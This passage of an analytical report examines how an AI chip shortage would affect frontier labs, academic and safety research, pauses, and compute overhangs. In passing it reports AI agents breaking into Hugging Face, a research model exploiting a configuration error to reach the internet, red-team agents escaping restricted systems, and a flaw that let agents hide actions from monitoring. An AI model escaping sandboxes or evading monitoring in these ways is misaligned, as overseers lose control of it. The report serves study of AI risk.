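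Ordinary progress in methods would account for less than a twofold saving over those six months. Copying, distillation or errors in the estimates probably explain most of the rest.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) asks whether labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference. Anthropic alone spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) combined. A more efficient method closes the gap only if it helps the poorer lab more than the richer one, which makes some routes better than others:

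- **Inventing better methods.** This is the only route that could put a poorer lab in front. But rich labs can run more experiments, pay researchers more, and get more out of methods that work best at large scale, so it may favor them.
- **Copying the leaders' methods.** Several labs released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, and a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, in seven months. But leaders also copy followers, especially when the followers publish their work.
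- **Distillation.** This could cut the compute needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold. It becomes less effective as the copy gets smaller. DeepSeek's R1 scored 80 percent on a mathematics competition test, and a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 73 percent, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 29 percent.

Epoch AI concludes that poorer labs probably can't make up a tenfold disadvantage, though it admits that the evidence is limited.

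Copying should also save research compute, because a follower that knows what works can skip many experiments. The spending data in Section 5 are mixed. MiniMax put a much larger share of its R&D compute into final training runs than OpenAI did, but Z.ai did not. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

A shortage alone would not stop distillation. Distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's API was processing 15 billion tokens a minute by the end of March 2026. At that rate, 4 billion tokens is about 16 seconds of traffic, so usage limits and higher prices would hardly matter. To stop it, leading labs would have to identify and exclude the copiers, or keep their best models for selected customers.

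The effect of a shock would also depend on its timing. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one lab develops a new way of training, jumps ahead, and loses its lead as others work out what it did. If chip deliveries stopped just after such a jump, followers could close much of the gap by copying the new method with the chips they already had. Late in a cycle, followers would have little left to copy, and the leaders' larger stock of chips would matter more.

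### Four kinds of lab

The table compares how each kind of shock from Section 1 would affect four kinds of lab.

| Kind of lab | New chips stop | New chips slow down or cost more | Installed chips fail or go offline | A supplier or government withdraws access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of data centers, such as Google | Keeps its chips but loses its planned growth | Has priority with suppliers, and may earn more by renting out chips | Loses its own sites, but can take capacity back from tenants as leases end | Has no landlord, but still depends on chipmakers |
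| Renter with long contracts, such as Anthropic | Keeps running chips but loses capacity that providers have not yet built | Pays the old rate until its contracts end | Could lose a large share if one site dominates | Has time to find other chips, though rivals may refuse to rent to it |
| Startup on short rentals | Loses chips to higher bidders | Pays more at once, or cannot meet the new terms | Competes with larger labs that need replacements | Loses access almost immediately |
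| Chinese lab under export controls | Loses foreign supply, but may still get Chinese chips | Waits behind American buyers or pays gray-market prices | Gains on rivals if the damage is in the United States | Falls behind while its rivals' supply improves |

The startup does badly in every column. Its best protection is a backer that can provide compute, and some venture capital firms now reserve clusters and rent them to the companies they fund. Open models also help, because a startup can build products on them without training its own. In a shock, it would keep any models it had already downloaded but would still need chips to run them.

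Losing installed chips could immediately change how the frontier labs rank in compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.4 times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025. If Anthropic had lost the Project Rainier campus, about 40 percent of its compute (Section 1), OpenAI's advantage would have grown to 2.4 times. If OpenAI had lost the same number of chips instead, the two would have had equal compute. New deliveries would shrink the effect over the following year or two.

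The effect on Chinese labs depends mostly on the cause of the shock. If a disaster stopped TSMC's production, American labs would lose far more planned growth in compute than Chinese ones, and Chinese factories might keep making some less advanced AI chips. Chinese labs would still lose the Nvidia chips they smuggle in or rent abroad. New export controls would affect only Chinese labs. Even without a new shock, Epoch AI thought in April 2026 that the gap between Chinese and American models was unlikely to narrow much over the following two to three years, because export controls limit China's access to chips and its own production is hard to expand quickly. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said the gap may already be widening. If he is right, a worldwide halt in chip production might slow that trend, because each delivery of chips was due to increase the American labs' lead in compute.

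## What would scarcity do to safety research and academic AI research?

A chip shortage would quickly hurt university researchers who rent compute, because rents would rise while their grants stayed the same. Researchers who own chips could keep using them but would struggle to add more. At frontier labs, managers decide how much compute safety teams get, and OpenAI reportedly gave its best-known safety team far less than it had publicly promised. Even so, a shortage might slow safety research less than capability research, which aims to make models more powerful, because some safety work needs few chips.

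### How much compute academics have

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and the better equipped could use 8 to 16. Only 10 percent had access to H100s. About two thirds rated their institution's computing cluster 3 out of 5 or lower, and one reported waiting up to three days for GPUs. The survey spread by word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, so the respondents may not be representative.

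A larger study, *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), found similar numbers. It examined 5,889 papers that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024, and surveyed 229 first authors. The accepted papers used a median of four GPUs, but only about 17 percent of papers stated a number. When the researchers compared 140 papers with their authors' accounts, 46 percent of the authors had used more GPUs than they reported in the paper.

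Most academics rely on chips their institution owns. In the 2024 survey, 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that a machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to own, while reserving a similar one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. Ownership would protect these researchers from a jump in rents, and most of their chips would probably keep working for years (Section 4). A shortage would affect them when they tried to replace or expand their clusters.

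### What happens to a fixed grant

By 2026, the cost of renting an H100 on a one-year contract had already risen 60 percent in a year, according to SemiAnalysis figures reported by Hindustan Times. Suppose a university team won a grant with $100,000 for compute and budgeted for a rent of $2.50 an hour. After a 60 percent increase, the rent would be $4.

The table shows how many times the team could train Pythia-1B, a small language model with one billion parameters. Khandelwal and colleagues found that one run takes about eight days on four H100s, or 768 GPU-hours. The last two rows add a supply shock to the 2026 increase, using the price model in Section 3 with an elasticity of 0.5.

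| Situation | Rent per hour | GPU-hours for $100,000 | Complete training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the team wrote its budget | $2.50 | 40,000 | 52 |
| After the 60 percent increase | $4.00 | 25,000 | 32 |
| The world then loses a fifth of its chips | $6.25 | 16,000 | 20 |
| The world instead goes a year without deliveries | $27 | 3,700 | 4 |

The last row is an extreme case (Section 3), but even in the second row, the team would have to drop more than a third of its planned runs.

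The team could apply for more money, but that has become harder too. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, made about 20 percent fewer new grants in fiscal 2025, although its total funding held steady. The share of proposals it funded fell from 26 to 19 percent. Among 57 US computing departments, annual research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the latest year, while spending at the 25th percentile barely changed. A shortage would probably hurt the poorer departments most, since they have less money to cover higher prices.

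### Public compute

Governments can give researchers computing time directly. The main US program for AI is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in 2024 and gives researchers access to chips, data and software. According to CNAS, Congress approved $30 million to continue it through fiscal 2026. The largest cloud companies planned to invest about $690 billion that year, roughly 23,000 times as much.

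If NAIRR spent the whole $30 million on H100s, it could keep about 860 of them running for a year at $4 an hour, compared with 1,370 at $2.50. Allen and Taufer report that the pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, so at $4 an hour the entire budget would cover roughly one H100 for each of them for a year. By contrast, one respondent to the 2024 survey expected Swiss universities to share 10,000 H100s under a national program.

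NAIRR also relies on donations, so its budget understates what it can offer. NSF counts more than 25 private partners. It says one of them, the cloud company Voltage Park, promised a million H100-hours, which is enough to run 114 chips for a year. But donors give up more income when rental prices are high, so donations might shrink in a severe shortage, when researchers would need them most.

NSF has since committed more money, awarding $35 million over five years in September 2026 for a NAIRR operations center (Bruch, 2026). The center will run the program's website, coordinate the organizations that supply compute, and train users, so this money will not mainly go to chips. NSF also announced a $100 million program of state and regional AI infrastructure hubs. If a shock came before the hubs bought hardware, that money would buy less of it.

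Researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive in the US, used about three quarters of the computing time on national academic systems between 2014 and 2023. Allen and Taufer also point out that the NSF award supporting ACCESS, the program that allocates much of this time, ends in 2027.

### How labs divide compute for safety

A safety team inside a frontier lab competes for chips with product teams and capability researchers. Its share depends less on money than on the priorities of the people who allocate the chips. At Google, co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the formal process and moves compute to projects he thinks are important, according to Hindustan Times.

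OpenAI's Superalignment team is a clear example of a safety team losing out when compute is scarce. OpenAI created the team in July 2023 to work on controlling future AI systems smarter than humans, and promised it "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years." *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team never received close to that share. Kahn's half-dozen anonymous sources said that OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and that managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra GPUs between budgets. The shortage prevented some of the team's more ambitious experiments.

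OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute." OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but it later said the pledge covered safety work across the company rather than one team. Kahn's sources disagreed about why the team lacked compute. Most said its access got worse after Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but one said the team had lacked compute from the start.

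The wording of the pledge made it hard to check. One source said the team never learned whether it would receive 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or most of the compute in the fourth year. The pledge also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, before two years of fourfold annual growth (Section 5). If "secured" meant chips already running, a fifth of the 2023 total would have been only about 1 percent of OpenAI's compute by the end of 2025. In a supply shock, a fixed pledge like this would remain a larger share of the lab's compute, because the total would stop growing.

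### How much safety work gets now

In a rare direct estimate published in September 2026, Anthropic said safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. R&D accounted for at least 66 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of the year (Section 5), so safety work probably used around 4 percent of the company's total compute. That week may not be typical, and the estimate depends on what Anthropic counts as safety work.

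Four percent of a frontier lab's compute is a lot by academic standards. For Anthropic at the end of 2025, it would be about 48,000 H100-equivalents, based on the estimate in Section 1, which is more than 50 times what NAIRR's $30 million could rent. How labs ration their own chips may therefore matter more to compute-heavy safety research than changes in university budgets.

Monitoring AI models for safety also takes compute. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI then expanded its monitoring of what its most capable models do during training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the compute needed for this monitoring at roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored. OpenAI did not disclose how much of its total compute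 it monitors, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out.

Labs might be tempted to cut monitoring in a shortage. If a lab uses 100 chips to run models and 20 more to monitor them, it could lose 20 chips and still keep all its models running by switching off the monitoring. It could also monitor fewer tasks or use detectors that need less compute, which would be harder for outsiders to notice.

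### Which safety research needs many chips

Some safety research needs a lot of compute because it involves running or training a very capable model. Testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities takes many attempts at long tasks. Automated alignment research, in which AI systems look for ways to make AI behave as intended, needs chips to run both those systems and their experiments. It would compete with automated capability research for the same hardware.

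Outside researchers face a more basic limit, because the strongest open models do not fit on the chips most of them have. At one byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill the memory of 35 H100s, while four H100s could hold a model of at most about 320 billion parameters. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* says that many researchers outside industry cannot pursue advanced safety work because running large models is expensive. The nonprofit offers them free time on 80 A100s, which are useful for many projects but too few to train a frontier model.

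Researchers can instead pay a lab to run its model and study the answers. This has become cheaper because token prices fell through most of 2026, despite rising chip rents (Section 3). But customers of a closed model cannot study its internal workings, and a lab short of chips might limit their usage.

Other safety work needs few chips. Researchers can design tests, develop theory, study how small models work internally, or write rules for when a lab should stop a training run. Universities already do much of their AI research at this scale. In the 2024 survey, 57 percent of academics used GPUs to analyze models, and only 17 percent trained models of under a billion parameters from scratch.

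### Would safety research lose more than capability research?

Safety work is easy to cut because it brings in little revenue and its benefits are hard to measure. OpenAI's managers refused the Superalignment team's requests for compute while the company's total compute was growing quickly, and they might give safety work even less if that growth stopped. Other work without immediate products seems to face the same pressure, since Hassabis complained that long-term research at Google DeepMind received too little compute (Section 7).

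But a lab would gain little by cutting safety research. If safety research uses 6 percent of R&D compute, as at Anthropic, ending it would give the rest of R&D only about 6 percent more compute. When OpenAI paused many research tasks in August 2026 until it could move them to more secure systems, it moved safety and alignment work first. This is weak evidence about what it would do in a chip shortage, because the bottleneck was secure systems rather than chips and OpenAI was under pressure after the Hugging Face attack.

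The same cut in compute might also reduce the output of capability research more than that of safety research. Suppose a field's research output is proportional to *C*<sup>*a*</sup>, where *C* is its compute and *a* measures how much it depends on compute. If *a* is 0.7 for capability research and a year without deliveries leaves it with 38 percent of its planned compute, it produces 51 percent of its planned output. The table shows what safety research would produce in the same year, depending on how deeply the lab cut safety research's compute. The values of *a* are only illustrative.

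| Safety compute, as a share of plan | Safety output if *a* = 0.3 | Safety output if *a* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 75% | 51% |
| 19% | 61% | 31% |
| 10% | 50% | 20% |

If safety research depends little on compute, a lab would have to cut its safety teams' chips to about a tenth of the planned number before safety research lost as much output as capability research. If the two depend on compute equally, safety research loses more output whenever its chips are cut more deeply. Dependence on compute probably varies within safety research. Theory and work on small models would continue almost as before, while tests of frontier models and automated alignment research could slow as much as capability research.

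A shortage would also push more researchers toward small models. Allen and Taufer write that academics have often turned a lack of resources into creative ideas that others later scaled up. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), which covers 13,921 papers on language processing, argues that more computing power does not guarantee influence. Hao and colleagues found that citations were only modestly linked to the number of GPUs, but more strongly linked to total computing speed. Neither result shows what the same researchers would have achieved with more chips, and citations are weak evidence of whether a safety method works. A method that controls a small model might fail on a frontier model, and testing it there would still require a large cluster.

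A lab could also protect safety research by taking chips from customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, taking chips from capability research delays new capabilities, while taking them from customers does not. Which source involves the smaller loss depends on how much customers would gain from the lab finishing its frontier models. The model assumes that compute keeps growing, though, and customers would already face limits in a shock. Labs still have some compute they could move to safety. Anthropic spent up to 7 percent of its compute budget on free use in early 2026, and moving that to safety could more than double safety's share.

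Regular disclosures would show which effect is stronger. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they allocate compute, and the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. If labs reported the share of compute that goes to safety every quarter, using a fixed definition, outsiders could compare the shortage of early 2026 with the easier market that followed in November. They would also need the total amount of safety compute, because the share could rise while the total fell. Separate figures for monitoring and research would help too, since a lab could give more compute to one while cutting the other.

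It would help to know whether managers refuse safety teams' requests for extra chips more often than other teams' requests. Kahn's sources described only the refusals to Superalignment, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's other researchers fared better. Both surveys of academia cited here predate the 2026 price increases. A new survey of the same institutions would show whether the increases reduced access.

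## Would a supply shock work as an unplanned pause?

A chip supply shock would delay frontier AI, but it would give pause advocates only part of what they want. No lab would have to trust its rivals to slow down, because none of them could buy the missing chips. But labs could keep training on the chips they had, and nobody would have to spend the extra time on safety. In one economic model, a year without growth in compute lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe if safety researchers learn enough from it, and raises the risk if they learn nothing. A shock would come closest to a pause if it stopped chip production worldwide for well over a year and governments had rules ready.

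### What advocates want from a pause

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Two weeks later, Deseret News (2026) counted 1,376 signatories, at least a quarter of them anonymous. The named signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

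In an open letter, frontier lab employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research. They wanted "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. The blogger thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking governments to prepare such tools, not to slow AI down immediately. Fortune (2026) quotes their view that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of the whole field.

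The signatories also acknowledged that no lab could risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) called on the labs to negotiate a pacing framework among themselves and let third parties verify it. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* had already proposed a scheme in which a failed test for dangerous capabilities would trigger a coordinated pause.

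The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) describes four ways a government could do it:

- **Stop improving frontier models.** Labs could, for example, have to use all their compute to serve customers.
- **Set minimum shares of compute.** Labs might have to spend 70 percent on customers and 25 percent on safety research that they publish, which would leave 5 percent for making models more capable.
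- **Restrict AI research to older models.** Labs could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- **Limit the risk itself.** Outside assessors would estimate the danger from each company, and the government would cap it at, say, a 1 percent chance of an existential catastrophe per month.

Auditors with the same access as employees would enforce these rules. The project recommends starting with the simplest option and moving toward the risk limit, which it considers the best but hardest to run.

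### How a shock differs from a pause

| | Deliberate pause | Chip supply shock |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to stop | Every lab that the law or agreement covers | Nobody, although labs cannot expand as planned |
| Use of existing chips | Customers and safety research | Anything, including larger training runs |
| Total compute | Keeps growing | Grows slowly or not at all |
| Methods | Improve slowly, because labs do less capability research | Keep improving, but more slowly than before |
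| When it ends | On an agreed date, or when safety conditions are met | When factories or trade recover |
| Enforcement | Auditors and inspections | No chips to buy, but no check on training |
| Preparation | Governments can write rules and train auditors first | Probably very little |

A planned pause could give safety researchers much more compute, while a supply shock might not. Suppose a lab has 100 chips and uses 50 for capability research, 5 for safety research and 45 for customers. If a government stops capability research and the lab moves those chips to safety, its safety researchers get 55. If the lab's compute also quadruples over the next year, they get 220. If a supply shock instead keeps the lab at 100 chips and its priorities don't change, they still get 5.

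A deliberate pause can also cover too few labs. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind the United States but would need about a year to catch up if American labs paused alone, because Chinese labs get much of their progress from copying American work. A worldwide halt in chip production would slow Chinese labs too, although they might still get some chips from Chinese factories (Section 7).

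A shock would end for reasons unrelated to safety. In a proposal for a federal framework, OpenAI argues that democratic processes, rather than any one company, should decide the pace of AI. In a shock, the speed of repairs at a chip plant might determine the pace instead.

### The case that a shock buys time

Labs don't slow down voluntarily because a lab that pauses alone falls behind its rivals. A worldwide shock would solve this problem. If TSMC stopped shipping, no lab would get new chips, though the richest labs could still outbid other users for existing ones (Section 1).

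A pause caused by a shock would also be easier to enforce than one set by an agreement. In *Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence and pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centers, and labs train models only in audited clusters. Inspectors would have to look for chips that either country had hidden, but neither country could hide chips that a shock had kept factories from making.

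A supply shock could delay AI long enough to help safety work. Two years without new chips might bring only six to twelve months of normal progress (Section 5), a delay of 12 to 18 months. Amodei has argued that slowing capability gains could give safety researchers another year or two to work on alignment, interpretability (the study of how models work internally) and testing. Some safety research needs few chips, so a shortage might slow it less than capability research (Section 8).

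### The case that it does not

A supply shock would leave existing models running. Many of the worrying AI incidents of 2026 involved models that labs had already trained. For example, OpenAI informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A factory fire in Taiwan would not have prevented that activity. A government imposing a deliberate pause could also order a lab to withdraw a dangerous model.

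A shock would also slow progress only gradually. In Section 5's model, a lab that moved chips into larger training runs would still make about ten months of normal progress in the first year, so a year-long shock would delay it by only about two months. The lab might take some of those chips from safety teams.

The people who could use the extra time might spend it dealing with the shortage. Even in the milder shortage of early 2026, an Anthropic co-founder was negotiating with Elon Musk for compute (Section 7), and in a worse one, managers would probably spend more time looking for chips. Governments would also have to deal with the economic damage, since cars, phones and weapons need chips.

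The cause of the shock also matters. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war over Taiwan would almost certainly slow AI by cutting off compute. But if leaders came to see advanced AI as a weapon during the war, the likely results would be secret national projects, attacks on data centers and little room for safety research or cooperation. An earthquake that stopped Taiwan's chip factories would cut off compute without those effects.

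A shock could even make a later pause less likely by shrinking the leader's lead. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, a forum post, tests this with two fictional companies from the scenario *AI 2027*. The American company starts with about nine times as much compute as the Chinese one. If China invades Taiwan in March 2026 and steals an advanced American model, the American lead shrinks to three months, too short for a safe slowdown. If the invasion comes in November 2026, the lead is eight months.

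This result depends heavily on the post's assumptions that the American company receives new chips 18 times more slowly after the invasion and that the Chinese company's compute keeps growing fivefold a year. In reality, China also depends on Taiwan for much of its compute. The post's general point is still reasonable, because a company with a small lead has less time to spend on safety before a rival overtakes it.

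When supply recovered, labs would have strong reasons to race again, because they would know that their rivals were also about to receive new chips and no agreement would limit how fast labs used them.

### What piles up while progress is slow

A compute overhang is unused compute that builds up during a pause and allows a jump in capability when the pause ends. Critics of pauses often raise this risk, and the AI Futures Project compares the idle compute to "dry tinder" that could lead to very fast progress if an international agreement collapsed. In *Plan A*, each side therefore threatens to destroy the other's compute if the agreement breaks down.

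Whether a shock creates an overhang depends on what it interrupts. The table uses a starting stock of 100 chips and an assumed normal growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, as in Section 1. Each interruption lasts one year.

| What happens during the year | Chips available when it ends | Chips one year later |
|---|---|---|
| Labs pause, and chip deliveries continue | 260 | 676 |
| A blockade stops deliveries, but plants keep working and store their output | 260, once installed | 676 |
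| Plants stop, but companies keep building new ones | 100 | 516 |
| Plants stop, and so does expansion | 100 | 260 |

A blockade of Taiwan could produce the same overhang as a deliberate pause, with chips piling up there instead of in data centers. But Taiwan's chip plants might not keep running through a year-long blockade, because they need imported memory, fuel and materials.

If chip plants stopped producing but construction of new ones continued, no chips would pile up, but the new plants would still open on schedule. Compute would therefore grow 5.2-fold in the first year after the restart, compared with 2.6-fold in a normal year. That is about 1.7 years of normal growth in one year.

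Other things could pile up while chips were missing:

- **Methods.** Labs would use most new methods immediately on the chips they had, so those gains would not be waiting for the end of the shock. The exceptions are methods that work much better in large training runs (Section 6). Labs might discover them during the shortage and get most of the benefit only afterwards.
- **Training data.** Labs could generate data in advance and save it for larger runs. The AI Futures Project warns that they might also do this before a deliberate pause.
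- **Money.** Labs could save what they would have spent on chips, and companies that rent out chips might earn more than usual. Investors might also lose interest if progress slowed, so the savings could be small.
- **Buildings and power.** Data centers finished during the shortage would stand partly empty, so companies could install new chips quickly when they arrived.
- **Orders.** A long queue of orders cannot make a factory produce more. It mostly affects who gets the first chips, although it could also encourage chipmakers to expand too much.

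A shock would therefore usually create a smaller overhang than a deliberate pause of the same length, but a larger overhang is not always more dangerous.

### How growing compute changes the risk of a pause

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models how a pause changes the probability of an AI catastrophe, which he defines as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The model begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it surpasses top human experts at nearly everything. Capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 between these two milestones:

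*dF*/*dt* = *φ*(*F*) × (*xK*)<sup>1/2</sup>

*K* is the lab's compute, which doubles every six months, and *x* is the share it spends on capability research. Because of the square root, four times as much research compute makes research twice as fast. *φ*(*F*) increases with capability because better AI systems speed up research. At full speed, the whole period takes 18 months.

The risk of catastrophe in each month is:

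*λ* = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *dF*/*dt*] × *e*<sup>−*S*</sup>

Here *h* is the danger of running a model with capability *F*, and it accumulates for as long as the model is in use. The second term is the danger of moving to a stronger model that nobody yet understands. It depends on how far capability advances, not how long that takes. *S* is safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. Adding up *λ* over the whole period gives the total hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*<sup>−*H*</sup>.

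Gan sets the probability at 75 percent for development at full speed (*H* = 1.386). The 75 percent comes from an example by the AI Futures Project and is not an estimate. Gan notes that one forecasting group put the risk of AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and that median answers in surveys of AI researchers were 5 to 10 percent.

**A pause with growing compute.** Suppose a lab stops capability research for 12 months at the start and learns nothing from safety research. Running the first model adds 0.00235 of hazard a month, or 0.0282 over the year. Meanwhile the lab's compute quadruples, so its research restarts at twice the original speed. The lab finishes about 11 months after the pause instead of 18, and spends less time with each of the later, more dangerous models, which reduces hazard by 0.201. The net reduction is 0.173, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about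 70 percent.

The overhang makes this pause safer because the lab does its waiting while its model is weak, then moves faster once its models are dangerous. If the pause begins after month 12.8, waiting adds more risk than the faster finish removes.

**A pause without growing compute.** If compute does not grow during the year, the lab resumes at its old speed and nothing offsets the extra 0.0282 of hazard. The probability rises from 75 to 75.7 percent. The increase is small only because the first model is not very dangerous. Halfway up the capability scale, running a model adds about 0.053 of hazard a month, and pausing there for a year would raise the probability to about 87 percent.

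A chip shock differs from both cases because labs keep doing research. Gan does not calculate this case, but his equations can describe a lab whose compute stops growing for the first 12 months and then grows at the old rate. Such a lab reaches the final milestone after about 25 months. The table compares the cases. The last column uses the value from Gan's main scenario, in which a year of safety research at the usual level cuts the danger of all later models by about 64 percent.

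| What happens at the start of the period | Months to the final milestone | Risk if safety research teaches nothing | Risk if safety research works as Gan assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interruption | 18 | 75% | 75% |
| 12-month pause, compute keeps growing | 23 | 70% | 52% |
| 12-month pause, compute stands still | 30 | 76% | 40% |
| Compute stands still for 12 months, research continues | 25 | 81% | 63% |

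If safety researchers learn nothing, the shock is the worst case, because the lab spends longer with every model and never makes up the time. If safety research works, the shock lowers the risk, but by less than either pause does, because the lab is already building more dangerous models while its safety researchers are learning.

The effect of growing compute also reverses between the two columns. When safety research works, the lab is better off without the extra chips, because finishing sooner leaves less time to learn. A deliberate pause could reduce the risk much further, to about 15 percent by Gan's calculation, if the lab moved its research compute to safety and then followed its original schedule a year late instead of catching up. A government could require both steps, but a supply shock would not cause the lab to take either one.

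The model probably makes the shock look better than it should in one respect. It ties safety knowledge to the share of compute that goes to safety, not the number of chips, so a freeze in compute does not slow safety research at all. The model also assumes that taking a step twice as fast is no more dangerous overall. If rushing adds danger, as people who worry about overhang believe, the faster finish after a pause would look worse. Compute in the model doubles every six months, faster than the world's stock was growing in 2026, which exaggerates how much a lab can catch up.

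### What OpenAI and Anthropic did with their pauses

OpenAI was one of two labs that briefly stopped some of their own work in 2026. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused frontier training and moved resources toward safety, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Time, 18 August). OpenAI described this work as securing its research systems, monitoring more of its models' written reasoning, and alignment research. The pause in training models for release lasted two weeks, according to OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra*, and the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

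OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's services, and used these to escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

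Outsiders could confirm only part of this. On 22 October two safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, described other weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organizations it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that neither had verified the fixes.

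Anthropic also halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks in the summer, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

These pauses show that a lab can do useful security work in days or weeks when it knows what went wrong. They are weaker evidence about a chip shock, because the companies kept all their chips and decided for themselves when to resume. The companies also chose to stop because of a security failure, so their engineers already had a list of problems to fix. The pauses were too short to test whether a lab would spend a year on harder alignment problems.

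### When a shock comes closest to a pause

Whether a supply shock would work as a pause depends mostly on how long it lasts. A halt of a few months would barely slow training, because labs could still install chips they already had and enlarge runs on existing hardware. After a year or more, labs would have used up both options, and progress would slow sharply. Governments could also write and pass laws in that time, and researchers could finish long projects. If everyone expected supply to return within months, labs would probably wait.

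The best time for a pause is less clear. The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, when the risk is greatest and AI systems are capable enough to help with safety. In Gan's main scenario, an early pause is better because what researchers learn protects every later model. But if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period and half of the early lessons go out of date, the best time to start a 12-month pause is about nine months into the period.

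A late shock would also slow research less if AI systems could already improve methods on existing chips (Section 5). AI Futures Project team members' median forecasts for when AI will fully automate software engineering range from 2027 to 2030, so a shock in the next few years could come before or after that point.

A loss of new chips for everyone, such as a long halt at TSMC or at all three makers of high-bandwidth memory, would come closest to a pause. Labs would keep the chips that safety researchers need, but no frontier lab could expand far. The loss of one lab's data center, or new export controls on one country, would mostly help rivals (Section 7). If rushing is dangerous, a gradual recovery would be safer than a sudden one because labs would have less new compute to use at once.

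A shock could also make a deliberate pause easier to keep by slowing compute growth. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause and watch each other for secret research. A country six months behind would at first need 12 months to catch up with the leader. Because compute keeps growing during the pause, that falls to 5.7 months after two years, which leaves the leader less time to respond to cheating. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being sustainable after about 19 months. If compute stayed constant, the same equations give a catch-up time of about 15 months throughout the pause. This works only if the shock affects both countries, and the example relies on assumptions about how much each one values the agreement.

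How much of the extra time people used would depend on how well they had prepared. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. The AI Futures Project wants to start testing a rule that labs spend 5 to 20 percent of their compute on published safety research. If a 20 percent rule were already in force when chip deliveries stopped, the lab with 100 chips would have to give its safety researchers 20 of them instead of 5.

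## Would a chip supply crisis sharpen competition between states?

A chip supply crisis would probably sharpen the rivalry between the United States and China, especially if it hit one country much harder than the other. If Taiwan's factories stopped for everyone, the American lead in AI compute would shrink slowly over several years. If the United States withheld chips from China, the lead would grow within months, and Chinese leaders might feel more pressure to act before it grew further. But a war over Taiwan would badly damage both countries, and they began formal talks on AI in 2026.

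### Who has the compute

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute on its soil as China, with shares of 72 and 10 percent (Section 1). China's share includes the chips it makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

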